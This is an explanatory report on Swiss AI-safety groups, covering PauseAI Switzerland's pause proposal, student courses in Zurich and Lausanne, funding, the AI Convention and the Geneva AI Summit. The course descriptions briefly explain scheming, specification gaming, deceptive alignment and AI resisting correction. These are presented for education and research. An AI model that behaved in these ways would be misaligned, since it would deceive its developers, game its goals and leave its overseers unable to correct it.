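# Switzerland's AI safety and risk community: PauseAI Switzerland, Pour Demain and student groups

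## What is Switzerland deciding about AI, and who is worried about catastrophe?

A few Swiss civil-society groups work on the risk that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. PauseAI Switzerland is the Swiss branch of PauseAI, an international protest movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI models. Pour Demain is a think tank that drafts policy proposals and takes them to officials and members of Parliament. Zurich AI Safety is a student group that brings people in Zurich into AI safety, meaning research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Safe AI Lausanne does similar work among students in Lausanne. The public record on some of these groups is thin, but they share the view that the most capable AI systems could do damage on a scale that existing law was not written to handle, and that governments should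 prepare before it happens.

*Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few large developers build. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a chemistry experiment. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. This could happen through misuse, for instance if somebody used a model to help make a biological weapon. It could also happen through loss of human control, if an AI system pursued aims that its developers never intended and people could no longer correct it or switch it off.

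Public attention to the risk of human extinction from AI rose in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, several heads of global technology companies called for a slowdown to give people time to better understand the threats from AI, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026). Until then, this demand had come mostly from protest groups.

Switzerland is writing its first AI legislation, which will put a Council of Europe treaty into Swiss law, and it will host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The groups want a say in both the legislation and the summit.

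### What the AI Convention requires

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, or AI Convention for short. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union and has Switzerland as a member. Negotiators met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, and non-member states such as Argentina, Australia and Israel also took part. The convention opened for signature in September 2024.

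A state that joins must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. It must uphold principles including transparency, non-discrimination, human responsibility for decisions, safety and privacy. It must also manage risks, give affected people a remedy, provide for oversight and report to a conference of the member states. It can largely choose how to do all this. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) examined the finished draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments. She welcomed the treaty but found many of its provisions "very general and abstract", because countries with very different legal systems had to agree on them.

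The convention is weakest on private companies. It binds public authorities directly, but each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies in full or address the risks through other measures. In her report, Ævarsdóttir called this "a significant loophole", since private firms develop and deploy many AI systems, and urged every member state to apply the treaty to companies in full. She also wanted to narrow the draft's broad exceptions for national security and defence. During the negotiations, civil-society representatives could submit written comments and speak in plenary meetings, but only prospective member states sat in the drafting group. Ævarsdóttir complained that this group settled some of the compromises on scope too late for the plenary to analyse them.

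The convention has no provision specifically on frontier AI. Its duties depend on how an AI system affects rights and institutions, and they apply to a frontier model in the same way as to a simple program that sorts job applications. Article 16 comes closest to the groups' concerns. It obliges states to manage risks and to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. Ævarsdóttir's report called for a firmer duty, under which states would have to set up mechanisms for imposing moratoriums, bans or limits, but this too concerned *uses* of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The halt to training new frontier models that a pause movement seeks is a different measure, and a state could carry out the whole convention without considering it.

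So a good deal depends on what each country adds when it writes the treaty into its own law.

### The Federal Council's choice

In February 2025, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, announced that it would ratify the AI Convention, which would bind Switzerland under international law. It would amend existing laws, sector by sector where possible, instead of passing one comprehensive AI act like the European Union's. It would also add non-binding measures for companies, such as self-disclosure agreements and industry solutions.

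The stated reasons were mainly economic. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* quoted the government's aim of using AI to strengthen Switzerland as a place for business and innovation while minimising the risks to society. At a later meeting held by the business network digitalswitzerland with ETH Zurich, Andrin Eichin of the federal administration listed the goals as innovation, the protection of fundamental rights and public trust in AI.

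Business associations were delighted. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that studies automated decisions, called the plan a step in the right direction but timid, and asked for faster action on sustainability, individual rights and the power of a few large companies. Gabriel Meier, a lawyer whom Swissinfo interviewed, thought Switzerland should stay close to the EU's AI Act, which Swiss firms selling into the EU have to follow anyway. Following his advice would also affect frontier AI, though the article did not discuss this, because the EU act, unlike the convention, places specific duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. None of the reactions Swissinfo collected dealt with catastrophic risk.

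One conclusion from the digitalswitzerland meeting was to "regulate the use of technology, not the technology itself". This makes sense for most AI, because a hospital and a bank face different dangers from the same software and each already has a regulator who knows the field. It fits catastrophic risk badly. If a model can help a layperson make a pathogen, or can escape its developer's control, the danger exists before any Swiss hospital or bank uses it, and no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for it. The counter-argument is that Switzerland has little to regulate here. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, estimates that the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the world's AI capacity, and a Swiss rule on training frontier models would currently apply to few developers, if any. I think both points hold, and together they suggest that Switzerland can influence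 catastrophic risk more through diplomacy than through its own laws.

As of early December 2026, the government had not published the draft law. In February 2025 Swissinfo expected proposed changes to the law by the end of 2026, but the government now plans to open the consultation on them in spring 2027. The latest official news dates from 28 October 2026, when the Federal Council took note of a progress report. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, general rules will cover only areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, and other changes will go into the laws of particular sectors. The Federal Office of Justice is preparing these binding rules.

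The Federal Office of Communications handles the voluntary part and published two papers the same day. One surveys the measures that federal bodies have under way or planned in their sectors. The other is a toolbox for associations and companies that want to write their own AI codes. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) also describes a two-level plan, with binding law below and guidelines and voluntary commitments on top.

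Bühlmann's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and oversight as the main subjects of the draft. Frontier AI is not among the announced topics. Oversight could in principle extend to frontier models, but nothing public indicates that the government intends this.

### From draft to law

Swiss legislation passes through several stages, and outsiders have more room at some than at others.

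Officials write the first draft. People outside the administration have no right to take part at this stage, but officials may invite them, as they did for a participatory working day in October 2025. Early contact is useful because a topic missing from the draft is harder to add later.

The next step is the consultation (*Vernehmlassung* in German). The Federal Council publishes the draft with an explanatory report and asks the cantons, the political parties and the main associations for their views. Anyone else, including a student group, can comment without an invitation. The consultation normally lasts at least three months. Officials then evaluate the responses, and the Federal Council decides what to change. It has no duty to adopt any proposal, and a submission from a canton or a large association carries more political weight than one from a group of volunteers.

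Consultations can make draft laws stricter or more lenient. According to an updated version of Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023), the Federal Council responded to the consultation on a planned law for online platforms by widening the protection of young people and including AI platforms. It relaxed a bill on large companies' duties towards human rights and the environment. According to Bundesrat's *Neues Gesetz für die nachhaltige Unternehmensführung* (2026), a press release of 25 November, the government used the consultation responses to focus the duties more narrowly on the highest risks, and it also reduced the possible penalties. Groups that want stricter AI rules can therefore expect company associations to use consultations to ask for lighter ones.

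After incorporating the comments, the Federal Council sends Parliament a bill and an explanatory document called a dispatch. Parliament has two chambers, the National Council and the Council of States. In each, a committee examines the bill first, and both chambers must agree on the same text. Outside groups cannot propose amendments themselves, so they need a member to do it for them or a committee to invite them to a hearing. Members can also act without waiting for a bill by submitting a motion, which requires the Federal Council to act if both chambers adopt it.

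Parliament has had another point of contact on AI since autumn 2026, when just under 30 members of both chambers formed a parliamentary group under Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party. The group plans its first event for the winter session and about two a year after that. Bühlmann reports that experts from business, science and society will present practical applications there. The software company Salesforce and swissAI, an association of AI users, support the group and supply expertise, and a consulting agency runs its secretariat. Supporters have no vote. Other organisations can join them, so an AI safety group could too, but businesses were involved first and the programme so far is about applying AI.

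Voters may have the last word, because a new law goes to a popular vote if opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its official publication. This *referendum* is an awkward tool for the groups in question, since voters can only accept or reject the law as it stands. If they campaigned against an AI law that does not cover frontier models and won, Switzerland would have even fewer rules. Citizens who want to add something need a *popular initiative*, a proposal to change the constitution, which requires 100,000 signatures in 18 months and is a large undertaking for small organisations.

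On the current schedule, the consultation is the next formal opportunity for input. If it starts in spring 2027 and runs for the usual three months or more, it will probably overlap with the summit in Geneva or end shortly before it. Parliament is unlikely to receive a bill before 2028.

### The Geneva AI Summit and Rösti's "minimal" rules

Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in a series after summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India. The Federal Council settled the summit's direction in August 2026 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) names two priorities: AI as a driver of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. Catastrophic risk would fit under the second, but the published aims do not mention it.

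Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit and will help define its themes. The organisers expect to spend almost six million francs. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), participants will come from governments, international organisations, science, business and civil society, and sponsors may not influence the agenda or the political results. The invitation to civil society matters to the Swiss groups, but the government has not said which organisations it will admit or whether they will take part in the official talks.

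Albert Rösti, the Federal Councillor for environment, transport, energy and communications, heads the department in charge. On 6 July 2026 he spoke for some forty states at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting in Geneva with participants from more than 170 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he said governments must recognise the threats from AI. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, which are human-rights concerns of the kind the AI Convention covers, but did not name loss of control over AI.

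Two days later Rösti told the press that international governance of AI is welcome if it is "minimal", the word that Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) focuses on. Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026) gives the fullest account. Rösti said that the United Nations should present these minimal rules and that the industry should adopt a system for certifying companies' good practice. He saw the summit as a chance to present Switzerland as a centre of innovation and an attractive base for AI companies. The government will invite these companies to parallel meetings to discuss positive applications. He did not want the summit's final message to concentrate on the threats of AI. He also expected concrete results and said that Switzerland could offer useful advice as a neutral intermediary, though he conceded that it has little weight next to the United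 States and China.

Rösti is not quite rejecting everything the AI safety groups stand for. He wants "minimal" regulation but leaves open what it should cover, so a short treaty on only the gravest dangers of frontier AI would fit. His wish to keep threats out of the foreground is harder to reconcile with the groups' aims, because a government that does not want to talk much about a danger is unlikely to spend its two days as host negotiating over it.

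Rösti repeated his position in Bern on 15 September, around the time of the technology executives' calls for a slowdown. He added that the summit can frame the national debate but does not replace domestic politics. By then, opposition had begun to form in Parliament. In *IA*, a column for the news site Blick, Hurni (2026), a Social Democrat in the Council of States, equated "minimal regulation" with maximal danger. At the start of October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Council members from all parliamentary groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. A motion to that end was already before Parliament, and in November the Federal Council opposed it while sharing part of its concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

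## What do the student groups in Zurich and Lausanne do?

Volunteers in the student groups mostly introduce students and engineers to AI safety and try to steer some of them into jobs in the field. A newcomer might attend a talk, take a short course, join a group that reads research papers, do a practical project and then apply for a research or policy job. Someone who already works in machine learning can skip the early steps. The groups have taken little visible part in the argument over the summit.

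Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment. *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Since 2022 the group has also organised talks, courses and social events. In early 2026 it had seven volunteers and advertised for a paid director. It is only partly a student group, because it also wants to reach experienced engineers at Google, IBM and Microsoft, which all have offices in the city.

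Safe AI Lausanne is a student association at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It is also a commission, or working section, of Effective Altruism Lausanne, a non-profit association at EPFL and the University of Lausanne. Safe AI Lausanne says it is interested in making advanced AI beneficial for humanity.

### From a first evening to a research paper

One evening in the main building of ETH Zurich, students gave a 90-minute introduction to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. They promised to cover what researchers are doing about it and how concerned the audience should be. According to *AI Safety Intro Evening*, 53 people went. The students also used the event to advertise a six-week course, AGI Safety Fundamentals.

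ZAIS still runs a course called AI Safety Fundamentals. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teaches a course of the same name, which suggests what the Zurich version is likely to cover, though the two may differ. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lasts eight weeks. It starts with how neural networks work and how quickly AI is improving, then turns to how training can give a model the wrong goals. It also covers safety techniques and policy.

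People who have finished the Zurich course can join Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group*, which expects some experience with machine learning. At one session, which drew 23 people, Alex Lloyd presented a paper on *scheming*, where an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Lloyd co-wrote the paper, which came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for this behaviour. Another session, on how a language model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated training data, drew 12. Zurich AI Safety also put Isaia Gisler's unfinished work on the same effect up for discussion at that session.

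Volunteers in Zurich set up a practical study group based on the curriculum of ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training camp for people who want to become research engineers in AI safety. The exercises start with the basics of deep learning, then cover *mechanistic interpretability* (working out what the calculations inside a network do), training by reward, and testing language models. Since few applicants get into the official camp, the Zurich group worked through a reduced version on Saturday mornings, in person or by video. Participants needed to know some mathematics and the programming language Python. *ML Bootcamp study group* records 15 people.

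Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) also runs events that need no preparation. Its AI Futures talks attracted up to 40 newcomers per session in 2025, according to an earlier ZAIS call for directors. *AI Futures Unplugged* is an open meetup without a speaker or an agenda, and eight people had signed up for one of these meetups. Most of these figures come from booking pages and may include people who registered but didn't attend. They suggest that several dozen people come to a talk and between ten and twenty-five to a session that requires technical knowledge.

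### Four Thursdays in Lausanne

The *AI Safety Fellowship* at EPFL taught beginners over four sessions in March and April 2026. Participants met on Thursdays from 18:30 to 20:00, read for 40 minutes and then discussed the text over a free dinner. They had no homework. The core text was the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety.

- **Week 1: why alignment differs from debugging.** A programmer can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code and rewrite them. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can simply find the faulty aim among them and correct it.
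- **Week 2: specification gaming and the limits of RLHF.** In *specification gaming*, a system scores well on the goal as written but misses what its designers wanted. A well-known example is a boat-racing program that learned to circle for bonus points and never finished the race. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Its weakness is that people sometimes prefer a wrong answer that sounds convincing.
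- **Week 3: inner alignment, mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment.** Even with the right training goal, a model may learn a different goal that happened to earn good scores. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. In *deceptive alignment*, such a model behaves well during training so that nobody changes it, and follows its own goal later.
- **Week 4: scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation.** *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI whose work people can no longer fully check, for instance with the help of other AI systems. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* concerns whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave as intended. Researchers study this by letting a small model train a larger one.

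Sixteen people attended the fellowship, which the organisers aimed at bachelor's and master's students from EPFL and the University of Lausanne, though others were welcome. Participants had to know the basics of machine learning, but not AI safety, and commit to at least three of the four sessions.

Six hours is enough to follow the main argument for why people might lose control of an AI system. All four topics are about that risk, and none covers misuse, law or politics, so a student could finish the fellowship without hearing of the AI Convention. The listed topics also leave out the case that these fears are exaggerated, though participants could make it in the discussions.

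In the same month, Safe AI Lausanne started the *AI Safety Reading Group*, which meets every other Wednesday. It is open to everyone, though some background helps, and seven people attended. In the earlier *AI Reading Group*, participants first cleared up what they had not understood in a paper and then debated its strengths, weaknesses and implications. The papers were not always about safety. For one session, participants read about a new type of language model because it looked promising.

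### A panel, the hackathons and Lausanne AI Alignment

Safe AI Lausanne's best-attended event on record is a panel discussion on 11 March 2024, which 72 people attended. Three months earlier, EPFL and ETH Zurich had announced the Swiss AI Initiative, a joint programme for transparent and trustworthy AI built around the new Alps supercomputer. The students wanted leading researchers to discuss how to combine safety with innovation while the programme was still taking shape.

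Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Horizons* lists four speakers. Carmela Troncoso, an EPFL professor, led the initiative's research on the security of language models. Sabine Süsstrunk, also an EPFL professor, was president of the Swiss Science Council, which advises the Federal Council on science policy. Václav Volhejn came from the AI security company Lakera, and Konrad Seifert from the Simon Institute, a policy organisation. So a student association could get a senior government adviser to speak, which the organisers of a much larger conference in Zurich did not manage a year and a half later.

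The practical projects in Lausanne are mostly hackathons, weekend contests in which small teams build something and submit it to judges. From 31 October to 2 November 2025, EA Lausanne's *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon* gave people at EPFL a place to take part in an international contest run by Apart Research, which specialises in such events. Teams could build models to predict AI progress or write policy briefs based on forecasts. They received mentoring and 400 dollars each in computing credits, and needed no forecasting experience.

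Lausanne AI Alignment (LAIA) hosted at least two other hackathons at EPFL. One was about interpretability. At another, the *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*, participants spent 48 hours looking for failures that arise only when several AI systems interact. Those whose demonstrations were included in a planned report with the Cooperative AI Foundation would become co-authors alongside more than 35 researchers from universities and companies. It is unclear whether any team from Lausanne did.

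LAIA and Safe AI Lausanne are closely connected and may be the same group under two names. Both were EPFL student groups with the same purpose, and Romain Graux hosted LAIA's multi-agent hackathon and co-hosted Safe AI Lausanne's panel. The Zurich group replaced "Alignment" with "Safety" in its name, so a similar change in Lausanne would be unsurprising. But no public statement confirms that the two are the same group, and the shared organiser shows only that they overlapped.

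### Zurich AI Safety Day

The largest event so far took place at ETH Zurich on 27 September 2025. ZAIS organised it with BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses in AI safety, after the idea came up in a BlueDot discussion group. *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, an account by the organisers, lists three aims: to bring experienced professionals and motivated newcomers into the field, to connect people who work on AI safety in Switzerland and Europe, and to prepare for further recruitment in Zurich.

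More than 350 people applied and more than 200 took part. The organisers wanted about 40 percent of participants to be new to AI safety and the rest to have experience in it, and 36.5 percent were new. In the afternoon, participants chose between tracks on technical research, governance and careers. According to BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day*, the technical track included interpretability and ways of testing models, and the governance track included international policy and controls on computing power. This was one of the few times a Swiss student event touched on what governments might do about frontier AI.

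Over lunch, more than 20 organisations staffed booths in the exhibition hall. They included the British government's AI Security Institute and the research organisations Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Palisade Research. Advance publicity described the exhibitors as hiring and looking for collaborators. In a survey afterwards, half of the respondents counted the exhibition among the most valuable parts of the day, and two-thirds named their one-to-one conversations.

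In the same survey, respondents gave an average rating of 4.63 out of 5, and 80 percent of them, roughly 68 people, said they had decided on concrete next steps. Only 85 people replied, about a third of those asked, and satisfied participants are more likely to fill in such a form.

The organisers also invited journalists and politicians, hoping to start a discussion about AI risks, but none came. This outreach was a side aim, and the organisers had only a month between the confirmation of their funding and the event. Still, the result fits a broader pattern. ZAIS can attract many people who are already interested in AI safety or could work on it, but it has shown much less ability to reach Swiss lawmakers.

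A successor, the Swiss AI Safety Days, was planned for 7 and 8 November 2026 at ETH. Its organisers wrote in *Save the date* (2026) that they were aiming for more than 300 participants and 30 organisations, with more staff and a longer planning period. They advertised the first edition as the "Best Event in Swiss AI Weeks", a prize from a local performance-art group.

### Effective altruism and the money

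Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Some give to charities that prevent malaria. Others have concluded that a catastrophe from AI would be so large that even slightly reducing its probability is worth more than most other good works, which is why an association devoted to helping others has a section on AI.

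Much of the documented money comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker close to the movement. It helped pay for Zurich AI Safety Day and gave Lausanne AI Alignment 21,092 dollars, through Effective Altruism Geneva, for a ten-day training camp. It also gave Effective Altruism Switzerland 90,756 francs for a Zurich coworking space for people who work on AI safety and other global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp* (2023) records a further 45,165 francs for a training camp, but the camp's connection to the student groups is unclear.

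The movement also helps with recruitment. Effective Altruism Switzerland gives career advice to people who come to ZAIS, and the two groups share an office building in Zurich with Apollo Research, a possible employer for students who attend the reading groups.

Depending on one movement has drawbacks. Funders can shape whom a group hires, and people who dislike effective altruism may stay away. The advertisement for a ZAIS director partly supports the first concern. Candidates needed a solid understanding of "the existential risk perspective", and the selection process included an hour's call with the main funder. A funder who pays a whole salary understandably wants to meet the person, but someone who thinks worrying about extinction distracts from present harms would be unlikely to get the job.

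People inside the movement have also raised the second worry. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups around the world, found that not all of its methods suited AI safety groups. It planned to move its support for them into a separate organisation, partly to attract a wider range of organisers, and argued that such groups "are not inherently linked to EA". For similar reasons, the Zurich organisers presented their event as an AI safety conference, because they expected the effective altruism label to attract fewer people who work in AI. Changing the label addresses first impressions but not the source of the funding, although the organisers were open about both the funder and their reasons. Published criticism of the Swiss groups in particular is hard to find.

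### Where participants went next

Neither group has published figures on how many of its participants later found work in AI safety. The individual cases on record are of organisers and speakers. Al-Hussein Saqr led Zurich AI Safety Day and then joined FAR.AI, one of the exhibitors, where he works on its alignment workshops and events. He was already in the field before the conference, having run community events for BlueDot Impact, according to FAR.AI's profile *Al-Hussein Saqr*, so his move is weak evidence of what happens to students who take a six-week course.

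ZAIS intended to close this gap with its paid director. The post was funded for 14 months from May 2026, with a salary of 75,000 francs. The director's duties included advising students and experienced engineers individually on their careers, pointing them towards research and training programmes abroad, and following up on their progress. The follow-up could eventually produce the missing figures.

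The director was also to explore what ZAIS could contribute before the Geneva AI Summit. The 2025 call was more ambitious and included using the group's network to move the summit towards safety. A contract that started on schedule would end at the end of June 2027, about a week after the summit.

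## What does PauseAI Switzerland want, and what has it done?

PauseAI wants a treaty that stops companies from training more powerful AI models until somebody knows how to make them safe. This demand comes from the international movement, and the Swiss branch has no separate programme on public record. Few of the branch's activities are documented. A co-founder gave an interview in November 2026, but there is no documented street protest by PauseAI Switzerland.

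Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about existential risks from AI. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

### Which models, and until when

The proposal that PauseAI (2025) dated 4 February is more precise than most of the movement's slogans. It would halt the training of any general-purpose model that meets one of three conditions:

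- It has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 calculations.
- Its developers can expect it to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations per second, would take about a month to reach 10^25 calculations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk.

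These limits are out of date. GPT-4 scored about 86 percent on MMLU in 2023, and the version PauseAI published in October 2024 named GPT-4 as the ceiling (PauseAI, 2024). For a demonstration in Brussels in February 2026, PauseAI instead asked for a pause on models "beyond the current state of the art", a ceiling that rises with every new release. The older wording would stop developers from training even a replacement for the models people already use, while the newer wording would let them keep working at the existing level.

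The movement has also changed its position on who must agree to a treaty. In 2024 it wanted every UN member state to sign. The 2025 text calls the involvement of the United States and China crucial, and also calls for a process that no single country can veto. These aims are hard to combine. A treaty without either country would miss many of the leading developers, so in practice either could block it.

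An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce the treaty. Developers would need its approval to release models and to start training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the pause would start, so the agency would supervise many more models than it stopped. For example, Apertus, the language model that EPFL and ETH Zurich released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and took roughly 6 × 10^24 calculations to train. The universities could still have built it, but only with the agency's permission.

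A version from April 2026 would give smaller countries a further role. A large enough coalition of states could veto the release of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe, for instance because they objected to the values its developers had given it (PauseAI, 2026).

PauseAI's texts differ on when the pause would end. Under the 2025 proposal, it would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The proposal says the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. The charter that PauseAI (2026) adopted in March sounds milder. Under it, the pause would last until binding international safety standards are in place, and the movement is not asking for a permanent stop. Governments could agree on standards in a few years even if the alignment problem remained unsolved. The 2025 proposal requires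 a guarantee of safety but doesn't describe a test that would establish one.

### A branch with one known founder

*Vers l'IA-pocalypse?*, an interview solidaritéS published on 27 November 2026, introduces Guillaume Martres as co-founder of PauseAI's Swiss branch. solidaritéS is an anticapitalist movement with sections in Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel, and its journal calls Martres a comrade. He describes PauseAI as a movement for a moratorium on developing frontier models, in line with the international demand.

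"Co-founder" implies at least one other founder, but there is no public record of who that is, when the branch started, how many members it has, which cities it is active in or what legal form it takes. A Swiss association can exist without an entry in the commercial register, so a missing entry would be weak evidence that the branch is not an association.

In February 2026, PauseAI's list of national chapters named people in twelve countries, but Switzerland was not among them. The Swiss branch may have started later, or it may be what PauseAI's charter calls a local group, an informal gathering of people in a city or country. In its guide for national groups, PauseAI asks recognised chapters to collect at least 20 signatures a month, hold a monthly social event and stage a public protest every quarter, though these are targets and forming a legal entity is optional. A chapter that met them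 would leave photographs and press releases behind. The lack of any suggests that PauseAI Switzerland is small, new or informal, though it could also be writing letters and holding meetings that nobody has recorded.

PauseAI groups elsewhere were busy in 2026:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | More than 300 people marched past the offices of AI companies |
| 1 November | Berlin | About 90 people rallied at the Brandenburg Gate |
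| 14 November | Paris | Pause IA, the French branch, called a march from the American to the Chinese embassy |
| 21 November | London | 1,500 people joined a "March against AI Extinction" |

The figures for the first London march come from PauseAI (2026) and those for Berlin from PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Boero's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (2026) announced the French march a week beforehand. solidaritéS illustrated its interview with a picture of the second London march. No account of these events, or of the February demonstration in Brussels, mentions a Swiss delegation, so they should not be counted among the Swiss branch's activities.

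PauseAI Deutschland also says that 153 professors support an appeal for an international agreement on AI safety. This may be the *KI-Gipfel-Appell* ("AI summit appeal") that the German group promotes. It is unconfirmed whether that appeal concerns the Geneva AI Summit or whether any Swiss professors signed it.

PauseAI often protests around AI summits. It demonstrated outside the first one, in Britain in 2023, and coordinated protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in 2024. The Geneva AI Summit in June 2027 is therefore an obvious occasion for the Swiss branch to appear in public.

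### Why stop now?

The case for a pause is that developers' ability to build AI exceeds their ability to control it. Companies are trying to create systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, although nobody has solved the alignment problem. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but they might not get a second attempt with a system that could resist correction, so PauseAI wants safety methods to come first.

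In its press release on the February march in London, PauseAI quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He said most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These figures are judgements about a probability nobody can measure. The argument would hold even if the estimate were much lower, because no government would license a power station with a 1 percent chance of killing everybody.

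PauseAI wants a treaty because a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals, and a country that stops alone loses ground to other countries. AI companies now make a similar argument. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would apply to every company, with verification that a slowdown was happening. The immediate cause was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI later connected to its own internal testing. The companies' support for common rules helps PauseAI's case, but a slowdown could still allow them to train larger models, which a pause would not.

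PauseAI believes a protest movement is needed even though think tanks already talk to officials. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians will not act until they have voters behind them, and that people who worry about extinction have neglected building this support. Fournes runs PauseAI's global organisation, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument has some force in Switzerland, where citizens can force a popular vote on a law.

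### Could anyone enforce it?

PauseAI wants to monitor the hardware used to train AI, because a treaty would do little if states could break it in secret. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* calls controlling computing power the simplest and most effective way to regulate AI models. The 2025 proposal adds inspections of data centres and chip factories, checks on financial flows, and rewards for whistleblowers.

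A more detailed plan from 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes a similar approach. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used for AI training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. According to the plan, these measures would be technically sufficient today, but the political will is missing.

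The weakness of both plans is that a fixed cap allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after five years a training run just under the cap of 10^25 calculations would produce a model that would take 32 times as many, about 3 × 10^26, to train today.

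PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, and perhaps need only consumer hardware. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on progress in chips. These limits would extend the rules from a few large companies to university researchers and electronics firms, which many people who support a short pause might not accept. A pause of a few years looks much easier to enforce than an open-ended one.

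The political objection is harder to answer. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a conditional pause assumes that states will restrain a technology they increasingly associate with survival, influence and military advantage. PauseAI replies that the pause has to be global because it does not expect any country to give up its advantage alone. Some experts in Fortune's report likewise suggest a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification. Rivals might gain from such a deal, but that does not mean Washington and Beijing want one.

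### What could a small country do?

The proposal urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause right away. A Swiss pause would be mostly symbolic, because Switzerland has few if any frontier developers and, as Rösti concedes, little influence abroad.

PauseAI argues that countries without leading AI companies can start the negotiations. At the Brussels demonstration, it asked the European Union to do so, and its German branch wants the German government to launch an agreement with other EU members and partners such as Britain. Switzerland is not in the EU, but as host of the next summit it has an unusual opportunity to raise the subject.

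Governments other than those of the United States and China are already organising. Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, reported in September that 22 heads of state and government were pressing for stricter international oversight of highly capable AI, while critics warned of a sham solution. So a small state would not have to act alone. It could help draft an agreement and collect signatures, but it could not make the United States or China sign.

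### Extinction and present harms

The issue of solidaritéS that carried the interview with Martres also printed an editorial with a different view, Antoine Dubiau's *IApocalypse?!* (2026). It begins with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September and warned that no other human activity was as dangerous to our species. Dubiau objects that debates about extinction, like those about a financial bubble, leave out the social relations behind the development of AI. On this view, asking whether a machine will escape control distracts from asking who owns it and who works for whom.

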